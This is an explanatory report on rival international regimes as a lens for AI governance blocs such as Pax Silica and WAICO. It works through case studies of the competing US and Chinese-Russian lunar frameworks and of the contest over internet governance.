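# Rival treaty blocs and the prospect of divided international AI governance

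## What rival international regimes are and how their rivalry can end

Governments make common rules for matters that cross their borders, such as shipping, epidemics or the use of outer space. When they cannot agree, groups of them sometimes write separate rules for the same matter, usually with a powerful state leading each group. By the middle of 2026 this had happened in artificial intelligence (AI), and Kazakhstan had signed up to both sides. In June it joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI and supply chains, and on 16 July it signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. Kazakhstan was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories also in WAICO, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an October 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

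Whether Kazakhstan can keep its partnerships with both camps depends partly on what it has actually signed and partly on whether either leading power requires members to stay out of the other camp. Washington may not want the arrangement to last. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning partner countries that membership of Pax Silica may be incompatible with rival frameworks, but *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026) reported in November that the department had not sent it.

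### Treaties, political commitments and organisations

People use the term "treaty bloc" loosely for arrangements of very different legal weight. A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, a set of guidelines for the Organization of American States, distinguishes it from a political commitment, in which states also promise each other some future behaviour but the promise has only political or moral force. A membership organisation is a standing body with its own members and organs. States often create one by treaty, and Hollis points out that such a treaty need not oblige anybody to behave in a particular way. A country can therefore join an organisation and take on hardly any rules.

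Several of the best-known blocs are not based on a treaty. The Artemis Accords, the US-led principles for exploring the Moon, are a political commitment, and Pax Silica's members sign a declaration. Lawyers are still working out what legal effect such texts have. In June 2026, Fife (2026) presented five provisional draft conclusions on non-binding agreements to the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts.

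An international arrangement can be effective even if its legal form is weak. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, describe the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States announced with ten partners in 2003. A few months earlier, a Spanish warship had stopped a North Korean vessel carrying missiles, but the vessel went free two days later because there was no lawful ground for seizing the cargo. The initiative has no formal structure or explicit legal mandate, but by late 2012 it had more than 100 participants, which had held close to 50 exercises and reportedly carried out dozens of interceptions.

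A bloc is a group of states aligned with one leading power's rules or project, whether or not a binding treaty unites them. The legal form matters mostly when a state's commitments conflict. A state bound by two contradictory treaties has to breach one of them, while contradictory declarations create a diplomatic problem that may be minor or may be more serious than a legal breach.

### Regimes and regime complexes

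A regime is the set of rules, institutions and expectations that governs one international issue. In the standard academic definition, the political scientist Stephen Krasner describes regimes as principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge". When regimes are rivals, the members of each bloc share expectations that differ from those of other blocs.

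A regime complex is a set of overlapping regimes on one issue, with no authority ranking them. The term comes from *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, in which Raustiala and Victor (2004) asked why the rules on owning seeds and plant genes had changed so unevenly. They found at least five separate regimes, including a 1961 convention on plant breeders' rights, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) and the 1992 biodiversity convention. A decision in one forum did not extend to the others or override them. Raustiala and Victor therefore expected governments to take each question to the forum that suited them best. They expected negotiators to spend much of their effort on the boundaries between agreements, using vague wording or "savings clauses" that mark where one agreement stops and the next begins. They still expected many contradictions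 to remain, which states would sort out in practice.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, reserve the term "regime complex" for three or more regimes with overlapping membership, which would exclude a contest between only two. This restriction hardly matters for AI, because many governance initiatives existed before the present blocs did. International organisations launched 166 between 2015 and 2021 and national authorities launched 154, according to a Council of Europe count cited in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023). That paper already called the result a regime complex and found no institution at its core.

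### Why states build a second regime

Morse and Keohane use the term "competitive regime creation" for cases where a dissatisfied coalition sets up a new institution, formal or informal, to challenge the rules, practices or mission of an existing one. They distinguish it from "regime shifting", where the coalition moves its efforts to another institution that already exists.

In their account, the process starts when a coalition fails to change an institution from within. If the coalition has no alternative, the institution carries on as before. If it has one and its threat to use it is believable, the institution should normally give way. A rival becomes likely when the other members doubt the threat, or when somebody with a veto blocks the change anyway.

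Germany's dispute with the International Energy Agency (IEA) shows the sequence, and also that a rivalry can fade. Germany thought the IEA was too attached to fossil fuels and led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in 2009, despite resistance from the United States and the IEA's secretariat. Seventy-five states signed at the founding conference. Four years later IRENA had well over 100 signatories, including the United States and all but two of the IEA's other members. The IEA had meanwhile become more supportive of renewables, and Morse and Keohane saw signs of a rapprochement.

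The theory fits AI only loosely. It assumes that a newcomer challenges an established institution, but AI had none, so two blocs can both be newcomers. The concept of an outside option still applies, because a state with an alternative bargains differently. In a two-bloc world, such states include the swing states, which are the countries that both blocs court but neither has secured.

### Kinds of division

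In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) distinguish degrees of division by how closely the institutions are connected, whether their core norms conflict, and whether the major states support the same institutions.

In synergistic fragmentation, one core institution includes nearly every country and ties the other institutions together. Biermann and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer, where the 1987 Montreal Protocol and its later amendments have different memberships but sit under one convention. In cooperative fragmentation, some important states stay outside the core institution, or the relation between norms is unclear, but there is enough integration to prevent open conflict. Climate policy was like this in 2009, when the United States belonged to the 1992 climate convention but not to its Kyoto Protocol. In conflictive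 fragmentation, the institutions are barely connected, have conflicting norms and draw different supporters. Biermann and colleagues again use the example of plant genes, since TRIPS strengthens intellectual property while the biodiversity convention affirms each state's sovereignty over its biological resources. They warn that the three kinds differ by degree, can coexist on a single issue, and change over time.

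Scholars disagree about whether division does harm. A small group of like-minded states can agree faster and may accept stricter rules. Biermann and colleagues doubt that this early speed helps in the long run. Rich countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol quickly, but two years later only ten developing countries had ratified it, and China and India joined only after substantial changes to its basic structure. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that rivalry can unblock a stalled negotiation. States must give something up to build a competing institution, so building one shows that they are serious about their dissatisfaction. The gains from cooperation shrink at first and may grow later. The argument concerns states that want an existing arrangement adjusted, so it gives less reason for optimism where a government wants to keep the other side out.

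### Three outcomes

These kinds of fragmentation describe how matters stand at a given moment. To say how a rivalry ends takes a second set of terms.

Convergence means that rival regimes come to share one set of rules, either by merging or by one displacing the other. One side can pressure the other into it. In the 1980s developed countries could not get stronger patent rules through the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where each country has one vote, so they moved the subject into world trade talks. Developing countries then had to accept the resulting agreement, TRIPS, or lose the tariff cuts that came with it. In 1994 and 1995 WIPO's assembly instructed the organisation to help its members comply with TRIPS. Convergence can also happen when one regime collapses, leaving only the other's rules in force.

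Interoperation means that rival regimes stay separate but accept, translate or connect to each other's rules and results. They do this through a gateway, which is a technical or legal arrangement that lets two different systems work together, such as a converter or a promise by each side to recognise the other's certificates. For example, a gateway linked the European Union's emissions trading scheme to the climate convention's transaction log in 2008, although those two systems were never rivals.

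Hardening means that joining or complying with one rival regime bars a state or firm from the other. This is stricter than conflictive fragmentation. For example, TRIPS and the biodiversity convention clash in principle, yet most countries belong to both.

A hypothetical example helps distinguish difference, contradiction and exclusion. Suppose two groups of states on the same sea each license ferries. The northern group requires a double hull and a yearly inspection, while the southern group requires a certified crew and a report of any leak within a day. The rules have nothing in common, but a ferry company can obey all of them and sail to every port, and the only drawback is the higher cost. If the two groups agree that one inspector may check for both licences, they have a gateway.

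The regimes would harden if each side changed one rule, so that the north forbade companies to give a ship's construction drawings to any foreign authority and the south required them to file those drawings at its ports. No company could comply with both rules, although neither group set out to exclude the other. The regimes would also harden if they kept their original safety rules, which don't conflict, but the south closed its harbours to any ship with a northern licence. This is an exclusivity condition, a demand that members of one bloc stay out of the other.

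Two regimes can also coexist for years without resolving their rivalry, with no gateway between them and no exclusion.

### Five tests

Five questions show which way a particular rivalry leans.

| Test | Convergence | Interoperation | Hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a state belong to both sides? | Yes, and the choice stops mattering | Yes, without penalty | No, or only at a heavy price |
| Do the obligations contradict each other? | No, one set of rules applies | They differ, but a state or firm can meet both | One side requires what the other forbids |
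| Is there a shared floor? | It grows until it covers the subject | Both blocs go on using it | Members of a bloc abandon it |
| Do gateways exist? | Nobody needs them any longer | Yes, and both sides rely on them | No, or one side shuts them |
| Which way are these moving? | Differences shrink | Links grow while differences stay | New bars appear |

Membership is the easiest sign of rivalry to check, but a list of members shows only what the leading powers have tolerated so far. The founding texts and the threats that accompany them also matter. The position of firms matters too, because a government may belong to both blocs while its companies have to choose between them.

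Two rules contradict each other only if a state cannot follow both, but scholars often say that rules "conflict" when they merely differ. Morse and Keohane say this of landmines, where an older convention restricts the weapons and the 1997 Ottawa Convention bans them. A state can satisfy both by not using mines. The case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national on the UN Security Council's list of terrorist suspects, is closer to a real contradiction. The Council required states to freeze listed people's assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European regulation that did so, because Kadi had no proper means of defending himself. European governments could not satisfy both bodies for long. The Council responded by creating an ombudsperson to review the listings, and in 2011 it made the ombudsperson's recommendations hard to overrule. By 2013, this procedure had removed 26 people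 from the list, and three requests had failed. The Council removed Kadi himself in 2012, though the European court still held in 2013 that the protections fell short. Even a true contradiction can therefore push an institution to adjust rather than harden its position, at least where the two sides have members in common.

A shared floor consists of rules or institutions that members of both blocs already accept. Shared vocabulary is not enough, since two blocs can both praise "safety" and mean different things by it. The 1992 climate convention was a shared floor. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which was built on the convention, but stayed in the convention itself, including its principles and reporting requirements. Similarly, an announced plan to recognise each other's test results does not work as a gateway until one side accepts a result from the other.

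The direction of a rivalry is the hardest thing to judge, and it can overturn the other answers. Observers of the two energy agencies in early 2009 would have seen a new body and an older one that resisted it. By 2013 the same tests indicated a much milder rivalry. The answers also need not agree. Two blocs may share technical standards and still fight over membership, in which case it is more accurate to report a separate outcome for each subject.

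### Catastrophic risk from AI

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm that crosses borders and cannot be repaired, such as mass casualties or lasting loss of human control over AI. Cihon and colleagues' examples of potentially catastrophic applications include AI-enabled cyberwarfare, lethal autonomous weapons and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An AI safety regime is a set of rules and bodies meant to prevent such harm, as distinct from arrangements for trade, chip supply or development aid. This distinction matters for the tests because two blocs can be bitter rivals over chips and minerals while neither has a safety rule for the other to contradict.

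## The Moon: the Artemis Accords and the International Lunar Research Station

The United States and China each plan a permanent base near the Moon's south pole, and each has recruited partners under its own documents. The United States uses the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that eight governments signed in October 2020. China and Russia lead the International Lunar Research Station, which they announced in March 2021. Both projects are interested in the same sites because permanently shadowed craters near the pole appear to hold water ice, which a base could turn into drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel, and a few nearby ridges get sunlight for most of the year. Few places offer both, so rules about landing, digging and keeping a distance from other bases matter more at the pole than elsewhere on the Moon.

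### The treaties underneath both projects

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds the United States, China, Russia and most other countries with a space programme. It had 117 parties as of October 2024, according to *The Legal Regime of Natural Resources of Celestial Bodies* (Vylegzhanin, Yuzbashyan and Suvorov, 2025). Under Article I, every state is free to explore and use the Moon and to access all areas of it. Article II forbids national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, occupation or any other means. A government cannot get round this by licensing a company to make the claim, because Article VI makes states responsible for what their private operators do in space.

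The treaty also has rules for states working near one another. Under Article IX, states must act with "due regard" to each other's interests. A state with reason to believe that its plans could cause harmful interference with another's activities must consult that state before going ahead, and a state that fears interference may request consultations. Under Article XI, states must inform the UN Secretary-General about their activities, including their locations, as far as is feasible. Article XII opens bases on the Moon to visitors from other states, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice.

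The treaty does not define harmful interference, and it requires states to consult but not to agree. It also has no special rule on natural resources, and lawyers interpret this omission in two ways. Some hold that the ban on appropriation covers ice and minerals, since the treaty does not separate a celestial body from what it is made of. Others compare the Moon to the high seas, where nobody can own the water but a fishing crew owns its catch. Vylegzhanin and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They argue that resources in the ground share its legal status, but that minerals are no longer part of the ground once they have been extracted.

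The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon's natural resources to be "the common heritage of mankind" and commits its parties to create an international regime for mining when mining is about to become feasible. The regime would share the benefits equitably, with special weight for the needs of developing countries and the efforts of countries that had explored the Moon. Neither Washington nor Moscow objected to the common-heritage clause when the UN's drafting committee agreed the text, but neither joined the agreement. Vylegzhanin and colleagues consider that clause the main reason. China has not joined either. Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024, which left 17 parties.

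The 17 parties to the Moon Agreement include members of both blocs. Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands have signed the Accords, as have Morocco, the Philippines and Türkiye more recently. Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Venezuela belong to the Chinese-Russian project. The two blocs' shared legal baseline is therefore the 1967 treaty, which does not settle the ownership of lunar ice.

### What the Accords ask of a signatory

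The Artemis Accords grew out of US negotiations over Japan's contribution to a planned station in lunar orbit. Gabriel Swiney, who was negotiating the deal as a State Department lawyer, recalled in The Space Review's *The Artemis Accords at five* that the Japanese side noted it did not cover the broader issues of going to the Moon together. The Outer Space Treaty was too general to plan missions with, he said, so the United States drafted something more specific than the treaty but broader than the station deal. Some of his colleagues in the US government had warned that the idea would provoke a backlash.

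According to their final section, the Accords are a political commitment and so are not eligible for registration with the UN. They cover civil space agencies but not armed forces, and they cover companies only where a government writes the principles into a contract with a firm working on its behalf. Signing them does not make a country a partner in the Artemis programme, NASA's effort to return astronauts to the Moon. Secure World Foundation's *Lunar Space Cooperation Initiatives* (2024) explains that a partner needs a separate bilateral agreement with NASA setting out what it will contribute and receive. The United States can therefore invite every country to sign the Accords while choosing which ones join the programme.

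Signatories promise "reasonable efforts" to use existing interoperability standards for infrastructure such as fuel storage, landing structures, communications and power, and to write new standards where none exist. The text does not name the standards or the body that would write them. Signatories also commit to sharing scientific results with the public "in a timely manner", but only "as appropriate", and this commitment does not cover private missions unless they fly on behalf of a signatory.

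The short clause on resources has caused most of the argument. Signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II, in effect adopting the fishing-crew reading of the treaty. They also agree to tell the UN Secretary-General about their extraction and to share their experience in UN talks on the subject.

The Accords' section on avoiding conflict introduces the safety zone, the area around an activity in which normal operations or an accident could reasonably cause harmful interference. A landing, for example, can damage distant equipment because there is no air to slow the dust kicked up by the rocket engine. The state running the activity announces the zone to the other signatories and the UN. It should base the zone's size on accepted scientific and engineering principles, adjust the zone as the work changes and end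 it when the work stops. Other signatories promise to respect reasonable zones by giving notice and coordinating before they operate inside one. Legally they may still enter, and the Accords repeat that all areas of the Moon stay open to everyone. Critics worry that a zone lasting for decades around the best ice would in practice work like a property claim.

Five years on, the signatories had not settled how the safety zones would work. Representatives of 39 of them met in Sydney in September 2025, and Ahmad Belhoul Al Falasi, who chairs the board of the UAE Space Agency, said afterwards that "a safety zone is not well defined", according to The Space Review. Neither a zone's size nor the meaning of harmful interference was clear. NASA reported that the delegates also discussed sharing expected launch dates, landing locations and the general nature of planned activities, which is information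 that any zone would need. They continued their discussions in Lima in May 2026 with a tabletop exercise on operating in complex lunar environments. By then, NASA (2026) expected more than a dozen landing missions over the next 18 months.

### What the station's documents contain

The Chinese-Russian project has a firmer legal basis than the Accords but far fewer published rules. The two governments signed a binding agreement in November 2022. It took effect in July 2024 for 20 years, with automatic five-year extensions unless one side gives notice. Other countries do not join this treaty. According to Interfax's *Russia, China plan 5 joint missions to Moon* (2024), the two space agencies sign separate bilateral agreements with each partner. A station partner may not know what other partners agreed to, whereas all Accords signatories sign the same public text.

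The fullest public account for partners is the *International Lunar Research Station Guide for Partnership* (2021), in the version that the Chinese and Russian space agencies, CNSA and Roscosmos, presented at the UN. It is mostly an engineering brochure. Partners can choose among five levels of involvement, from helping to plan whole missions down to supplying one instrument or working on the ground with the data. The guide schedules reconnaissance until 2025, construction from 2026 to 2035, and use of the finished station after that. A joint working group has a subgroup for legal affairs, but the guide contains no provisions on safety zones, ownership of extracted material, or whether a partner may also join the American side.

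The principles officials have stated elsewhere are very general. *The International Lunar Research Station (ILRS)* (Shen and Wang, 2025), written from the Chinese agency's lunar centre, mentions peaceful use and shared benefits. In their joint statement of April 2021, the two agencies promised to open the project to all interested partners (Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2021). The nearest thing to a rule on data is a remark by Han Siyuan, a Chinese space official, who described the cooperation philosophy as "free riding plus data sharing" (quoted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2024). This seems to mean that partners' instruments travel free in return for their data. The treaty between China and Russia also protects intellectual property, according to TASS's *Russian State Duma approves agreement with China for cooperation on lunar station*, so some results may stay private.

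The use of lunar resources is one of eight fields of cooperation listed in the translated extracts from the treaty that the website Inside Outer Space published. In Vylegzhanin and colleagues' reading, the station would use lunar material only to support missions in space, while the Accords also anticipate commercial mining. The difference may be less sharp than they suggest, since Wu Weiren, the chief designer of China's lunar programme, told Chinese television in 2024 that the station would "enable scientific exploration and resource development".

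The station may have unpublished rules. Secure World Foundation reports that no details of its principles are public, and expects them to resemble the Accords because the planned activities are so similar, which is reasonable but unconfirmed. An organisation that could write common rules has also been slow to form. Chinese officials meant to found a cooperation body for the station in 2023, but in August 2025 China Daily was still describing an international committee and a headquarters as plans.

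### Who has joined

All signatories to the Accords are states. Their number grew from eight in 2020 to 60 in January 2026, when Portugal signed (SpacePolicyOnline, *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal*, 2026). By 17 July there were 70. Four more countries, including Croatia and Côte d'Ivoire, helped bring the total to 76 in late September (Dooren, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*, 2026). Vietnam became the 78th signatory on 28 October (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026).

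Countries began joining the Artemis Accords faster in the spring of 2026. Of the 11 that joined between January and mid-July, nine did so after NASA presented its plans for a Moon base in March and Artemis II carried a crew around the Moon. NASA has since invited every signatory to take part in the base. The timing suggests that governments sign partly for access to a programme that is making visible progress, and perhaps less for the principles. Some small members don't yet know what they gain from membership. Al Falasi said in Sydney that "some members are trying to find their value add".

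The station's members are harder to count. *International Lunar Research Station attracts more partners* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported that in April 2025 a senior official of the Chinese agency put them at 17 countries and international organisations, plus more than 50 research institutions. Only 13 of the 17 are identifiable states: Azerbaijan, Belarus, China, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand and Venezuela. Two international organisations, including the Asia-Pacific Space Cooperation Organization, joined in April 2024, according to Xinhua's *China announces new partners for International Lunar Research Station* (2024). That leaves two members unexplained, and Vylegzhanin and colleagues found no official list that would identify them. Wu's target is 50 countries, but the number of states has not visibly changed since Senegal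 signed in September 2024.

The research institutions do not commit their governments. They include an astronomy association in Colombia, a university in Kyrgyzstan and an Indonesian satellite company. SpaceNews interpreted the number of such partners as a sign that China was having trouble attracting states. Many are from countries that have signed the Artemis Accords. The University of Sharjah, for example, is in the United Arab Emirates, a founding signatory.

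Three states had joined both projects by July 2026:

| State | Joined the station project | Signed the Accords |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Senegal | September 2024 | July 2025 |
| Serbia | By July 2024 | July 2026 |

The agencies themselves confirm several of these entries. The Chinese Academy of Sciences recorded Senegal's agreement with China's space agency on 5 September 2024, and *NASA Welcomes Serbia as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Low, 2026) announced Serbia as the 69th signatory on 16 July 2026. All three states turned to China before the United States. Türkiye, which had reportedly applied to join the station by 2024, signed the Accords in August 2026.

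Nobody appears to have punished the countries that joined both groups. Payload reported that US officials have told countries they need not choose. The US government treats the double members as a gain. Mike Gold, who helped write the Accords at NASA, called every member of the station project that signs them a "special victory" in SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026). Other countries have looser ties to both sides. Bahrain has signed the Accords and is building an instrument with Egypt for China's Chang'e-7 mission to the lunar south pole. Peru, another signatory, is tied to the station through its membership of the Asia-Pacific organisation.

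### Barriers and contacts between Washington and Beijing

Small states can move between the camps more easily than the two leaders, the United States and China, can deal with each other. The main obstacle to their cooperation is the Wolf Amendment, a condition that the US Congress has attached to NASA's budget since 2011. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation or coordination with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies. NASA can get an exception if it certifies to Congress, 30 days in advance, that the activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology or data and involves no Chinese officials whom the United States has linked directly to human rights abuses. The ban does not cover multilateral meetings.

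American export rules reach further, because they also apply to American components in other countries' spacecraft. The UAE had arranged for its Rashid 2 rover to fly on Chang'e-7. In 2023 the *South China Morning Post* reported that US arms-export rules had blocked the flight because the rover contained restricted American parts. The Accords did not forbid the UAE to work with China, but its suppliers' obligations had much the same effect as a ban. The European Space Agency, by contrast, chose to stay out of the station, a decision SpaceNews attributed to Russia's participation after the invasion of Ukraine.

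Some scientific exchange continues between the two blocs. China's published rules for borrowing lunar soil from its Chang'e-5 mission invited foreign researchers to study it, according to the National Astronomical Observatories of China's *China encourages international cooperation on lunar sample study*. In late 2023 NASA certified to Congress that NASA-funded scientists could apply. In April 2025 the Chinese space agency approved loans to seven institutions in six countries, including Brown University and Stony Brook University in the United States. All of these countries except Pakistan had signed the Accords.

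The two agencies also exchange warnings. In 2021 they shared orbital data to keep their spacecraft around Mars apart. For years, when a NASA satellite and a Chinese one looked likely to pass too close, NASA had written to the Chinese and offered to move its own. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, who led NASA's work on space sustainability, told a conference in Sydney that the Chinese had for the first time contacted NASA, asking it to hold still and offering to manoeuvre their satellite instead. The message concerned one pair of satellites and created no standing procedure, but it shows that the Wolf Amendment leaves room for a narrow exchange about safety when both sides can see the danger.

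Wider talks take place in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which has more than 100 members and decides by consensus. A working group there has been discussing the law on space resources since 2021 and is due to deliver recommended principles in 2027. In 2024 the committee added a team on consultation about lunar activities, with co-chairs from Romania, which has signed the Accords, and Pakistan, which has joined the station project. Consensus gives the United States, China and Russia each a veto, so anything the committee adopts will be acceptable to all three and may therefore be vague.

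### Two landers at one ice deposit

In a hypothetical case that the rules do not settle, a NASA lander arrives first on a ridge beside a dark crater. Because later supply flights will blast dust at anything nearby, NASA announces a safety zone with a radius of two kilometres. A Chinese lander then sets down two and a half kilometres away to drill the same ice deposit, and China's agency announces a safety zone with a radius of one kilometre. The two zones overlap by half a kilometre, and the best ice lies in the overlap.

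| Question | Outer Space Treaty (binds both) | Artemis Accords (US side only) | Station's published documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a state announce its zone? | No concept of a zone, but states inform the UN of activities where feasible | Yes, to signatories and the UN | No provision |
| Must others keep out? | No, but they owe due regard | No, but signatories give notice and coordinate first | No provision |
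| Must the two sides talk? | Yes, if one expects its plans to cause harmful interference | Yes, a signatory coordinates with "any relevant actor" | No provision |
| Who may take the ice? | No special rule | Extraction is allowed in principle, with no order of priority | Use is planned, with no order of priority |
| Who decides a dispute? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

China should have asked for talks before landing if it had reason to think its engines would damage NASA's equipment. NASA has the same duty before each supply flight that could spray the Chinese drill. Under the Wolf Amendment, however, NASA may have to give Congress a month's notice before its engineers, who know the flight plan, can discuss it with their Chinese counterparts. The ban does not cover the State Department, which could hold the talks instead, but the two teams of engineers would then have to communicate through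 diplomats.

If the talks fail, the Accords don't oblige either side to respect the other's zone. China never promised to respect American zones, and the American promise covers only zones "established pursuant to these Accords", which excludes China's. NASA also has no commitment to tell China how it arrived at two kilometres, because signatories agree to explain the basis for their zones only to other signatories. Both governments would have to rely on the duty of due regard, and each could argue that the other was ignoring it.

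Nobody owns the ice while it is in the ground, and neither country may claim the deposit, so whoever drills faster gets more. Under American law, a US company owns the ice it extracts. China has no such statute, and is planning the station on the assumption that it will use local material. Arriving first carries no legal right, but the zone around the first lander may discourage a second from coming close, which can have the same effect in practice.

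If a supply flight then wrecks the Chinese drill, the 1972 Liability Convention applies. A state pays for any damage its spacecraft cause on Earth, but it pays for damage to another country's equipment in space only if it was at fault. The published zones could help to prove fault, since they would be evidence that the pilot's side knew who was working there.

If the lander were Indian instead of Chinese, the situation would be only partly better. India has signed the Accords, so both sides would owe each other notice, an explanation and coordination before entering, and their agencies could speak freely. They would still have no rule on who moves or how to divide the ice.

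If a Thai instrument flew on the Chinese lander, Thailand's space agency would be committed to openness and coordination under the Accords, but the Chinese crew running the lander would not. Thailand could still keep both sets of promises, because nothing in the station's public documents forbids what the Accords call for. An unpublished confidentiality clause in its agreement with China could create a conflict.

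### The five tests

Membership is the clearest evidence, and it suggests that the two projects can interoperate. States may belong to both, and three do without having been penalized. The leading power on one side even welcomes the overlap, unlike the draft US letter on AI coalitions. However, joining both lunar projects adds few obligations, because the Accords require almost nothing of a country without a lunar mission. The UAE's rover is a better test of what happens when hardware is involved.

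The published obligations do not contradict each other, but this finding is provisional because one project has published hardly any of its rules. The strictest legal barrier between the two sides comes from American domestic law and predates both projects by about a decade.

Both camps accept the Outer Space Treaty and argue within its terms, but few arrangements connect them. Some sample loans and collision warnings pass between them, though these depend on case-by-case permission or goodwill. Neither side has agreed to recognise the other's safety zones, and the two have no common lunar standard for power or communications.

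Membership of the two groups increasingly overlaps, though no state belonged to both before December 2024. The Accords gained 23 signatories between June 2025 and October 2026, while the station's list of states did not change. If this continues, the projects could converge on American terms, but signatures from small countries put little pressure on China, which can build its base without them. For now the projects coexist. Smaller participants can join both, but the division between the American and Chinese space agencies, which will carry out most of the landings, is close to hardening.

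### A split between programmes, or law made outside the UN

Observers disagree about what the two sides are competing over. Some see Artemis and the International Lunar Research Station as engineering programmes competing for partners and prestige, and consider the legal texts secondary. Most provisions of the Artemis Accords repeat or fill in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The Accords are not binding, only partly define safety zones, and allow signatories to join the research station project.

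In the other view, the Accords are a way of making law without the UN. Vylegzhanin and colleagues trace the steps that led to them. In 2015 Congress gave American citizens property rights in the space resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the UAE and Japan later passed similar laws. In an April 2020 order, President Trump rejected the idea of space as a global commons and told officials to seek joint statements with other countries in support of resource use. The Accords followed six months later. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy, in *Introductory Note to the Artemis Accords*, write that the Accords may help to develop the existing treaty framework or may fragment it by abandoning multilateralism.

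A non-binding text could have this effect under the law of treaties. When a treaty's meaning is unclear, lawyers look at how its parties have since applied it. Practice that shows agreement among all the parties counts as evidence of what the treaty means, even if that agreement is not binding. A state's silence can count as acceptance if it had reason to object. The Accords now have about two-thirds as many signatories as the Outer Space Treaty has parties, and every signatory has stated that extraction is not inherently appropriation. The Accords cannot settle the point while China and Russia dispute it, but each new signature makes the opposite reading harder to defend.

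The second view is therefore stronger for the resources clause, but it fits the rest of the text less well. The promises on data and interoperability mostly coordinate a programme. Safety zones could fit either view, depending on whether states outside the Accords start to announce zones too or refuse to recognise them.

The dispute over resources is also narrower than the rhetoric around it. Vylegzhanin and colleagues are Russian lawyers, two of them at the foreign ministry's university, and they too conclude that a state can own minerals once it has extracted them. They object chiefly to the forum, arguing that such rules need a multilateral agreement negotiated in the UN committee. American officials do not reject that committee. Valda Vikmanis, who directs the State Department's space office, told an anniversary event in December 2025 that the Accords had been a good forum for discussing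 how to extract resources responsibly, and that this included advancing the subject at the UN. The working group's principles, due in 2027, will be the first test of whether China and Russia can accept in the UN the rules they object to in the Accords.

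## The internet: one network, contested treaties

The United States and China can build separate Moon bases, but no government has built a second internet. Users value the network because it reaches nearly everyone, so a country that left it would lose much of that value. Governments have instead fought over who should make the rules. They have written competing treaties on some internet issues and restricted what people inside their borders can see, but their networks have continued to exchange traffic.

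### Two views of who should decide

Under multistakeholder governance, companies, engineers and civil society groups make decisions alongside governments. Most of the internet's technical rules come from such bodies. Volunteers in the Internet Engineering Task Force write the protocols computers use to exchange data, and ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates domain names and the global pool of addresses. Defenders of this model argue that the people who run networks can tell which rules will work. They also like that no majority of states can order a change to the whole network.

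Under intergovernmental governance, states decide, often in a UN body where each has one vote. Supporters point out that governments are responsible for dealing with crime and security online, while nobody elected the engineers or the companies. Developing countries add that following dozens of technical meetings takes money and staff they don't have. They also objected that ICANN managed the address system under a contract with the US government. That objection weakened when the contract ended in October 2016, though ICANN still has to obey American law.

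Much of the intergovernmental case rests on digital sovereignty, the doctrine that a state has final authority over the networks, data and online content in its territory. China and Russia are its main promoters. Russia's "sovereign internet" law of 2019 requires operators to install equipment that lets the state filter and reroute traffic. European officials also call for digital sovereignty, but they usually mean relying less on foreign suppliers of cloud services and chips, so a government that endorses it does not necessarily want more censorship.

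### The Dubai conference of 2012

Supporters of the two views clashed in December 2012, when 151 states met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty that sets general principles for telecommunication services between countries. States negotiate the treaty in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Much of the revision was uncontroversial, including provisions on roaming prices, electronic waste and access for disabled people. A few passages divided the conference, although their wording in the ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) is milder than the dispute suggests.

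Under one article, states should try to ensure "the security and robustness" of international networks, and under another they should try to limit "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" (roughly, spam). Opponents feared that governments would cite the first article to control networks and the second to inspect messages, since a spam filter has to examine what it blocks. The ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed the updated International Telecommunication Regulations* recounts how their objections led to a line stating that the regulations do not address content. The line narrows what a government could claim under the treaty but doesn't explain how anyone could stop spam without examining messages.

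Some states also wanted the preamble to recognise member states' right to access international telecommunication services. Governments under American sanctions had a practical interest in this, because US companies had withdrawn services from some of them. Other delegations replied that human rights belong to individuals and that a telecommunications conference should not invent rights for states. The conference voted to include the right.

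The conference also attached a non-binding resolution on the internet. It repeats earlier UN language that "all governments should have an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance" and invites states to discuss internet policy at the ITU. It also endorses the multistakeholder model, so it includes each camp's principle.

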